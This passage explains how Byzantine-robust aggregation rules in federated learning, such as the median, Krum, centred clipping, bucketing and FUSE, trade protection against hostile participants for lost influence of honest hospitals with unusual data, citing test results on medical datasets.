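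Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 to one weight in a shared model. The average is 1.4 and the median is 1.0. Using the median protects the model if the fifth hospital is lying, but if that hospital is honest and has different patients, its data has almost no effect.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested robust rules on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may send anything). The table gives scores out of 100 when every participant was honest and had an equal say, but the server was guarding against one attacker:

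| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Krum | too few hospitals | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Krum, which uses only the update closest to its neighbours, did badly. The median lost about 3 points on breast cancer and 5 on skin lesions but improved the heart disease model.

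The robust aggregation rules discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data, and the median gave it about half an equal share of influence. For skin lesions, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the images and also got about half an equal share. A developer therefore can't assume that robust aggregation always hurts small participants or always protects them.

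Giving more weight to hospitals with more data created a different problem. The largest skin centre then held more than half of the total weight, so the weighted median equalled its update and the other five centres had practically no influence. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43%, compared with 74% under a weighted average.

Malkani also measured how much accuracy falls when an honest hospital is left out. With plain averaging on the heart data, leaving out Cleveland lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. When Cleveland took part but sent hostile updates, accuracy fell by a further 7.2 points. So more than half of the damage from a hostile Cleveland came from losing its honest data, and a filter that wrongly excluded the hospital would cause the same loss. Accuracy on an excluded hospital's own patients could fall much further, by up to 34 points for heart disease and 42 for skin lesions.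 The models were simple and the groups small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

### The limit when honest participants differ

As with the disputed route ratings, no rule that sees only what participants send can completely avoid this problem. Suppose ten hospitals estimate how common a complication is, and up to two of them may be lying. Eight report 10% and two report 30%. This could have happened in two ways:

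- The two high reports are false, and the honest average is 10%.
- The two high reports are true because those hospitals treat sicker patients, and two of the eight low reports are false. The honest average is then (6 × 10% + 2 × 30%) / 8 = 15%.

The server receives the same numbers either way, so its estimate must be at least 2.5 percentage points off in one of the two cases. In general, if there are n participants, f of them may be hostile, and the unusual group differs from the rest by d, then:

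unavoidable error ≥ f × d / (2(n − f))

The error grows in proportion to how much honest participants differ, and it disappears if they are all alike, since d is then 0. Allouah and colleagues proved a more general limit for training, which Malkani summarises. When participants' data differ, robust rules fail at a share of attackers well below the one half at which they would fail if the data were alike.

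Attackers can exploit these differences. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), hostile updates become harder to tell from honest ones as participants' data become less alike. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) says that an attacker can stay within the normal spread of honest updates in every round and still do serious damage over time.

### Remedies for unlike participants

One remedy, called bucketing, makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server puts participants into small random groups and averages each group's updates. An unusual hospital still influences its group's average, which is less extreme than its own update. But an attacker also influences its group's average. If 2 of 12 participants are hostile and the server forms six pairs, the hostile share can double from 17% to 33%. Bucketing also needs more than twice as many groups as attackers, which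 is impossible with four hospitals.

Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with the ones most similar to it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives a condition under which this improves robustness:

hostile share < κ / (8 + 9κ)

Here κ describes how far attackers can skew the underlying rule's output. For any κ, the right-hand side is below one ninth, so the condition never covers a group in which more than about 11% of participants are hostile.

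Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull the model. The server starts from a reference point v and multiplies each update's distance from it by:

min(1, τ / distance)

An update within τ of the reference point counts in full. One at four times that distance keeps its direction but only a quarter of its length. In Malkani's tests without an attacker, this never reduced performance by more than 0.2 points, and the largest skin centre kept 83% of an equal share of influence, compared with 48% under the median. When the largest hospital attacked, its hostile updates reduced performance by 1.2 points on heart disease and 2.9 on skin lesions, but 8.7 on breast cancer. These results are good evidence for limiting influence instead of refusing input, at least in small groups.

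Some systems give more weight to participants whom the model serves badly. Each of these participants multiplies its update by its own loss, so a higher loss produces a larger update. A filter that rejects large updates will then reject the participants the system is trying to help. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such filter rejected 22% to 36% of honest updates from the fifth of participants with the highest loss, and caught only 61% to 69% of hostile updates.

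Their own method, FUSE, uses a trusted set of 20 labelled examples per class to work out what kind of update each class produces. An honest update of any size should be a mixture of these. FUSE first rejects updates that are implausibly large even for a participant the model serves badly, then rejects those that fit the mixture worst. It rejected 0% to 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates and 86% to 99.8% of the hostile ones. FUSE can do better than a filter that sees only the updates because the trusted set gives it outside evidence.

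FUSE still failed against one attack on a news classifier, where it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the hostile ones. Its guarantees also assume that participants differ only in how many examples of each class they have, so they don't cover a hospital whose patients' tumours look different.

The developer must also set the number of attackers FUSE should assume, and FUSE rejects that many updates whether or not anyone is attacking. If the number is four and all ten participants are honest, it rejects four honest updates. In a test on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept the number at four while they reduced the real attackers from four to none. Robustness hardly changed, but the share of their intended influence that honest participants kept fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.
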